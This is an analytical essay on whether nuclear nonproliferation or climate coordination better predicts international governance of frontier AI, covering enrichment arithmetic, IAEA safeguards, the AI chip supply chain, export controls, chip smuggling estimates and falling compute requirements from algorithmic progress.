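# Nuclear Nonproliferation and Climate Coordination as Models for Governing Frontier AI

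## The two comparisons and what each predicts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. Nobody yet knows whether governments could jointly limit it, so people often look to two precedents. Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to new holders, and its record suggests that a handful of powers can contain a dangerous technology by controlling a scarce material. Climate policy tries to get states to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The record there suggests that states will sign an agreement and then leave the costly part to one another.

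### Training runs, the NPT and Paris

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. These numbers are random when training starts. The developer feeds in text, code and images, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments of text, the network can write, program and answer questions. In a further stage, the developer gives it scored tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The finished model is a file of the resulting weights. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running in data centres for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power those chips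 supply, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so a network with one trillion weights that reads twenty trillion fragments needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is the main agreement on who may have such bombs. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise not to pass nuclear weapons on or help others build them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for access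 to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge of disarmament talks. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, before the treaty, checks compliance. Its accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, are meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*,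 a study for the research institute RAND, counts ten that have ever had it, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Nuclear diplomacy has still had a bad year. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the NPT's latest review conference ended without consensus.

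Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each member writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. It must pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting that pledge and report on its emissions and progress every two years. Technical experts review these reports, followed by the other members. Every five years, members also assess their collective progress, and the next round of pledges is expected to go further. However, Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement* that members have no legal obligation to achieve their pledges, and that the agreement relies on transparency to hold them to what they promised. Its compliance committee has a non-adversarial mandate to help members comply.

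### The arguments as chains

The nuclear argument is that control is feasible because bombs are difficult to make and deliver. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium must be produced in plants that are large and few enough to watch. A bomb is also of limited military use until its owner can get it to a target, and missiles and bombers are expensive. Few states can afford all this, so an agreement needs the consent of only a few.

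The chain deliberately leaves out secrecy. Vermeer points out that efforts to keep weapons expertise from spreading were necessary but imperfect, that each failure was irreversible, and that a determined research programme could reach the same results without stealing anything. Nonproliferation came to rely on physical things: fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. The chain can hold even if a good deal of knowledge leaks, as long as the material stays under control. When people apply the argument to AI, chips take the place of uranium, and the argument depends mostly on the first link. Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear model may fit if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and involves physical assets that someone can monitor. The model is much less useful if there is no such asset.

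In the climate argument, a state that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself, but the benefit, a slightly cooler planet, is a public good that goes to everyone, including states that cut nothing. A state that abandons its cuts saves money and faces almost no penalty. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it, and control fails.

Climate coordination can fail even when it produces a treaty. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for developed countries, and Bodansky recounts that relatively few countries would accept a further round of them. Paris then achieved almost universal acceptance, in part by letting each state choose the substance of its own contribution. Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*, reporting on the UN's October 2026 emissions review, puts warming at 2.6°C by 2100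 even if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* adds that the plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035. If AI follows this pattern, we should expect an agreement that a great many states sign but that contains very little.

The nuclear and climate arguments could both hold for AI. The nuclear argument is mostly about whether anyone could enforce a limit, and the climate argument is about whether anyone would want to accept the burden of keeping it. For example, chips might be easy to track, but governments might still prefer not to track them.

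### Who makes the comparisons

The nuclear comparison has the more famous advocates, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he and two colleagues expected that AI far beyond human ability would eventually need "something like an IAEA", an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. But they also wrote that they would not try to stop such systems altogether, because the cost of building them was falling each year, the number of builders was growing rapidly, and a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime. Those reasons are hard to reconcile with a nuclear model, which depends on high costs and few builders.

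In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew on both precedents in a *Guardian* interview that October. He wanted to start with something like the UN's panel of climate scientists and build up, perhaps one day, to an equivalent of the IAEA.

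American officials have often drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Invoking it is a call to build advanced AI first, which is nearly the reverse of what Altman meant in his essay, so saying that AI is "like nuclear weapons" settles little about policy. Gibbons thinks the comparison has won out over dozens of others and is misdirecting American policy. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks,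 and should come first.

The climate comparison has fewer well-known supporters, but they explain its mechanism more fully. *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, by the philosopher Juvshik, responds to a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for at least six months. Juvshik argues that a company that paused would fall behind, while its rivals would gain ground and still benefit from any safety the pause provided. He sees the same pattern between countries, where the United States might regulate while China and Japan carry on. He calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" because neither emissions nor the risks of AI stay in the country that produces them. Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, which confuses the argument slightly, because a company can exclude anyone who does not pay for its model. The argument only needs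 the reduction in risk to be a public good, which is much easier to accept.

Chesterman attributes the weakness of AI governance to three things: the shift of power from governments to companies, each state's fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and the poor record of global institutions on collective problems, "epitomized by the climate crisis". In the same essay, he defends his 2021 proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, while listing the obstacles to it. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, he writes, whereas AI is amorphous. International organisations have little room for private companies, which do most of the work in AI. Governments also negotiated the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki fresh in memory. Chesterman and Hassabis both borrow from the nuclear and climate precedents, which is a reason to doubt that anyone has to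 choose one and defend all of it.

### What an imperfect analogy can teach

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that the two technologies differ too much. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Hatz (2025) examined how scholars had used the comparison in 43 works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", then screened titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such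 as AI-enabled weapons.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four areas. The first draws on the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The second deals with strategy between rival powers. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because the other could attack its AI infrastructure. The third covers treaties and institutions, and includes most of the debate over an IAEA for AI. The fourth concerns safety rules within a single country and borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations, including the law on who pays after an accident. Because these comparisons differ, a flaw in one may not affect the others.

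Hatz accepts the standard list of differences: AI is a general-purpose technology, it consists largely of software, private firms lead its development, it changes fast, and people disagree about its dangers. She argues that the differences can themselves be instructive. Nuclear history provides terms for describing strategic rivalry, and using them can show exactly where AI departs from the pattern. It also offers warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Anyone drafting an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead can expect a similar response. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. And because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy, equally drastic ideas are easier to discuss now.

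This defence is persuasive, with two reservations. First, the selection rules removed works that criticise the comparison in general terms or recommend nothing, so it is not very surprising that the remaining 43 put it to some use. Second, the defence works better for scholars than for anyone who wants to copy an institution. A proposal to inspect data centres the way the IAEA inspects enrichment plants needs the two to be alike, at least in the respects that make inspection work. Hatz makes the same point when she separates her functions of analogy from the direct transfer of policy.

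Finding where each precedent resembles AI requires comparing them one trait at a time. Vermeer compares four older technologies this way, asking whether each carries security risks, has both civilian and military uses, has high barriers to entry, and involves controllable physical assets. Nuclear technology has all four traits, while encryption software, which governments largely failed to contain, lacks the last two. The table below breaks nuclear nonproliferation and climate coordination into more specific features and gives the prediction each yields for AI.

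| Part | If AI follows the nuclear precedent | If AI follows the climate precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Advanced chips are scarce and trackable, so a few suppliers can withhold them | The input is too widespread to withhold, so limits have to reach every user |
| Know-how | Ideas leak, but they are of little use without the controlled input | Know-how spreads freely, and sharing it makes restraint cheaper, as cheap solar panels do |
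| Delivery | Turning possession into use takes further costly and visible steps | Harm follows from the activity itself, with no separate step to block |
| Verification | Inspectors and satellites catch a violation before it pays off | Reports and reviews reveal shortfalls, but nothing much happens to the violator |
| Membership | A few powers can set terms and bring the rest along | Nearly every state has to join, and the terms weaken to let them in |
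| Payoffs | Those who hold the technology gain by stopping its spread | Each state gains by leaving restraint to the others |
| Institutions | A binding treaty with a standing inspectorate | Voluntary pledges with regular reporting |

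## The controlled input: fissile material and AI chips

The nuclear argument carries over to AI only if chips are about as hard to make and as easy to track as bomb material. Chips are certainly hard to make, but tracking them has gone less well, partly for physical reasons and partly for political ones.

### Making bomb material

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. A mill grinds the ore and extracts a powder called yellowcake, which a chemical plant converts into a gas. Centrifuges spin the gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the outer wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so an enrichment plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in series. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235. Uranium is classed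 as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or above, and bomb-makers prefer about 90%.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, an operator must dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Used fuel is dangerously radioactive, so the work requires thick shielding and remote handling.

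The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns it into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted leftovers, known as tails. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

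SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails of 0.3%, takes (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of natural uranium, of which about 217 kg ends up as tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU. A significant quantity at 90% weighs about 28 kg, so producing one takes roughly 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

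Most of the enrichment work comes early. Making 1 kg of uranium at 90% takes 27 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, and producing that fuel takes about 143 SWU. Enriching it to 90% takes only 50 more, provided the plant stops stripping the leftovers once they fall to the natural concentration and feeds them back in at the start. A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about three quarters of the work. By the time uranium reaches 4%, the plant has removed most of the uranium-238 it would otherwise have to keep processing.

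This arithmetic determines breakout time, the time a party would need to obtain the forbidden capability after abandoning its commitments. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, but just over three months from uranium fuel enriched to 4%. Because legal power-station fuel can shorten breakout time this much, the IAEA has to count it too.

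### The chip supply chain

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip but usually owns no factory. It sends the design to a foundry, which prints the circuits onto silicon discs in layers. The foundry does this by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated disc and chemicals then etch the pattern into it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only machines from the Dutch company ASML can supply it at commercial scale. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it running without delays. Finally, a data centre links thousands of finished chips with fast cables so that they can share one training run.

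Only a few firms matter at each step. Chips differ greatly in power, so *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The design shares in the table use this unit and come from the graphics publisher Voronoi. The data-centre share comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

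| Step | Main firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Of the compute these five shipped in late 2025, Nvidia had 65.5% and Google about 22% |
| Lithography | ASML | Sole supplier of EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory made outside China |
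| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |

Nvidia's share may be slipping. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's own chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's figure and about twice what Google shipped in late 2025. But both designers are American, so the shift hardly affects how many governments a chip agreement would need.

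Advocates of chip controls emphasize this concentration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting countries that set conditions on nuclear trade. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the group's lists, whereas some steps in the chip chain depend on a single company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three companies at many of the steps and concludes that the chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. This slightly overstates the difference, because the group's dual-use lists cover goods such as vacuum pumps and special steels, which have many non-nuclear customers. Enrichment itself is about as concentrated as chip-making, since four companies (Russia's Rosatom, the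 European firms Urenco and Orano, and China's CNNC) do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment.

### How many chips a frontier run needs

AI has no agreed significant quantity, but the closest equivalent is 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield describes as having become the standard threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run by 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable estimate of useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

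The first model to pass this mark in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Current trends point to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok-3's successor, Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. The largest run so far is probably bigger, since leading developers rarely publish these figures and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

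In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the institute's later estimates imply about 22 million by the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 chips, or about one in 750 of the 22 million. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is about one part in 50,000 of the world's stock of roughly 1,240 tonnes. Someone hiding such a run therefore has to hide a much larger share of the world's supply than someone hiding material for a bomb. The 29,000 chips also draw around 40 megawatts, including the data centre's cooling and other equipment.

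Chips are harder to police than fissile material because so many people have a legitimate use for them. Hardly anyone needs uranium enriched to 90% apart from some research reactors and naval ships, so a few kilograms in a warehouse are alarming in themselves, whereas a few thousand H100s could belong to a bank, a university or a film studio. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute in use is outside the top laboratories.

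### Chips as centrifuges

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners and millers turn ore into yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low- or high-enriched uranium. Foundries turn raw materials into chips, which a data centre uses to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. The case for controlling compute does not depend on this comparison, because large clusters of chips are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, processing power is quantifiable, and there are few suppliers. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and share.

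Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is inexact. A chip processes data, so its proper counterpart is a single centrifuge, and the counterpart of a data centre is an enrichment plant.

Nuclear control has two layers. Exporters restrict the sale of centrifuges and their parts, and the IAEA separately weighs and measures the uranium that goes through them. If a plant receives 10 tonnes and ships out 9, inspectors know to ask about the missing tonne. Chip controls offer only the first layer. A data centre's input is text and code, which developers can copy endlessly, and its output is a file of weights. An inspector could count every chip in the building and still not know whether the operator had used them that year to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. To find out, the inspector would need information about the computation itself.

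Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation that detectors at ports and borders can pick up, and many safeguards techniques match these emissions to the material's known properties. Chips have no distinctive emissions and are easy to hide among other electronics. Sastry and colleagues suggest using unique identifiers and a registry to track each chip from the foundry to its data centre, which would help only if someone checks the identifiers in person.

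They add that a highly capable model has more uses than enriched uranium, and that publishing a model's weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, because whoever downloads them can skip the training. They also warn against idealising the nuclear system, which governments built over decades in response to crises. Even so, they see it as proof that a worldwide regime can govern a technology that many states want. That point is fair but limited, because the nuclear system owes some of its success to the second layer, which chips lack.

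### Smuggling

American export controls on China are the best evidence on whether governments can control chips. The United States imposed licensing rules on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

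Smugglers typically work through a company outside China that orders servers as if for its own use and passes them to brokers. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server-maker Supermicro helped divert $2.5 billion of equipment this way, through a front company that could not store or use most of what it bought. Once the chips are in China, anyone can resell them legally.

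Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege about 282,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, then discounts that figure for false or exaggerated allegations and scales it up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the likely number of vendors in the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods share some press reports, and no one has measured the share of smuggling that gets detected, which is the most important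 number in the first method. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% for that share, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled in the known cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for another 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap in the company's inventory. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing processors may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI treats this evidence as weaker than an indictment. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

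Prosecutors have continued to bring cases. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports new charges in December 2026. One of the accused heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (CBS News, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

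If the central estimate is right, there are enough smuggled chips for more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they are too scattered to be used that way. Each run needs its chips in one tightly connected system, and many of the known sales were of a few hundred chips or fewer. A laboratory that wants 29,000 chips needs suppliers on the scale of the two big cases, both of which investigators have found.

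### Chinese production

Most states that built the bomb against the wishes of the existing nuclear powers made their own fissile material. China is now trying to make its own AI chips, but export controls have slowed it considerably. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip performs roughly half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

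The controls on chip-making equipment seem to matter more here than the controls on finished chips. Without EUV machines, Huawei's foundry, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Memory is the tightest limit at present. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will probably make this year, about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. An examination of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it is expected to get domestically in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

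These are forecasts about a secretive company, and Chinese engineers may find ways around the bottlenecks, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the forecasts were well off. China would still have substantial computing power. The equivalent of 880,000 H100s would in theory be enough for about thirty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, although Huawei's less mature software would waste more of the capacity. A regime would therefore succeed if its goal were to keep China far behind the United States, but not if its goal were to keep anyone in China from training a model on the scale of Grok-3. For bombs, the absolute number matters most, because even one is enough to change how other states behave.

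### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can use them abroad by renting part of a data centre in, say, Malaysia. It sends its data and code over the internet and receives the trained weights the same way. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. In *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, the Korean journalist 황 (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres.

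Uranium has no equivalent to renting compute. A state could pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium, but it would still have to bring the material home through customs and IAEA accounting. Renting also makes it hard to define how much compute a country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes access to Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on China's likely workloads, is 2.8 million, though it involves a lot of guesswork.

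The United States closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

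"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting one training run between neighbouring buildings. It seems strict enough to prevent frontier training while allowing smaller uses.

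A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and it may struggle to recognise a Chinese company that rents through several intermediaries. The rule also covers later changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by importing chips for one customer and then switching to another. The rule is too new to have an enforcement record.

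American policy has also been unsteady. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of certain models. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system, and the new rule formally repeals most of it, including the category for weights. 황 cites an Axios report that President Trump had ordered a crackdown on chip diversion while his commerce secretary held it up. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to point out about its own regulation. The nuclear suppliers have also had disputes, but they do not usually rewrite their main restrictions every year.

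### Missing uranium and missing chips

Nuclear controls have also had gaps. Since 1993, governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database, though most involve items such as medical or industrial radiation sources, not bomb material. Seizures of weapons-usable material have been small. In one of the largest, in December 1994, police in Prague found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity.

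Factories and governments have lost track of much more. In the 1960s, a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. Some former American officials believe it went to Israel, but no one has proved it. The US Department of Energy's history of its plutonium stockpile shows about 2.4 tonnes less in the physical inventory than in the books, or some 300 significant quantities. The department attributes the gap mainly to measurement errors and material left in pipes and waste. After the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify where about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was. That uranium contained enough uranium-235 for about ten significant quantities.

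The American plutonium gap, about 2% of everything the country produced or acquired, is similar in percentage terms to the 3% of the world's AI chips that smugglers may have taken to China. But most of the missing plutonium probably never left the site, whereas the smuggled chips went to people who wanted to use them. Nuclear accounting has also had decades to improve, and governments can use it to detect missing material even when nobody has confessed or talked to a journalist. To detect missing chips, they have mostly had to rely on informants, reporters and mismatched trade statistics.

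Smuggled chips do lose their importance faster than stolen uranium, which helps chip controls. Uranium stolen in 1994 would work just as well in a bomb today. A chip lasts several years, and the world's stock grows so quickly that each chip soon matters little. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, China's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have fallen from 3% of the world's stock to about 1.5% within a year, counting only Nvidia's new production. Chip controls can therefore keep a country behind despite some smuggling, as long as the smuggling stays small relative to new production. But they cannot keep it below a fixed level of capability for long, particularly if developers keep finding ways to reach that level with fewer chips.

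## Know-how: how fast the input requirement falls

An input control works only while people need a lot of the input. For nuclear weapons that has been true since 1945, because physics sets the amount needed. For AI, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year, and nobody knows exactly how fast.

### Critical mass

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes, and above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. For a bare sphere, the critical mass is about 50 kg of uranium-235 or 10 kg of plutonium-239.

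Bomb designers can reduce the amount of material they need by surrounding it with metal that reflects neutrons back into it, or by compressing it with explosives. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the density cuts the requirement to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb used both methods and needed about 6 kg of plutonium. Critics of the IAEA argue that a skilled designer could now use much less than its 8 kg figure. But explosives can compress metal only to a limited degree, and physicists found the main ways to reduce the requirement during the Second World War. The agency can therefore keep using the same units for decades.

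AI has no known equivalent of critical mass. The compute a developer needs depends on how much a model learns from each operation, and researchers keep increasing that amount with better network designs, better training methods and cleaner data. They usually call all of this algorithmic progress, although data may account for much of it.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next piece of a text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

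L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues then let each weight and each piece of text count for more each year, and calculated how fast their value had to grow to match the actual scores. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

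The run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If the requirement halves every eight months, matching its result t months later takes 29,000 × 2^(−t/8) chips for the same 100 days. After two years, or three halvings, that is about 3,600 chips. At the ends of the confidence interval for the halving time, it is about 700 or 9,000.

This figure may be unreliable. Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only the first stage of training, whereas much recent progress has come from a later stage, in which developers train models on scored tasks.

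In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to update the estimate. Because individual tests soon become too easy to be informative, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves ability. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that compute requirements fall sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold because results differed widely between the three families, each of which contains only four models.

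A simpler method gives higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, Scher drew a line through the successive models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The compute needed typically fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the lines. The rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic, commenting under the paper, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and also suspected that newer models were better tuned to the tests. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for developers catching up with an existing model, and forecast roughly a 13-fold fall over the next year for one particular score.

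Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the input requirement falls tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He also concedes that his 2024 study wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which could have made its rate up to nine times too high.

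| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed after two years to match the 29,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 3,600 (700 to 9,000) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 800 (12 to 29,000) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 290 (12 to 7,250) |
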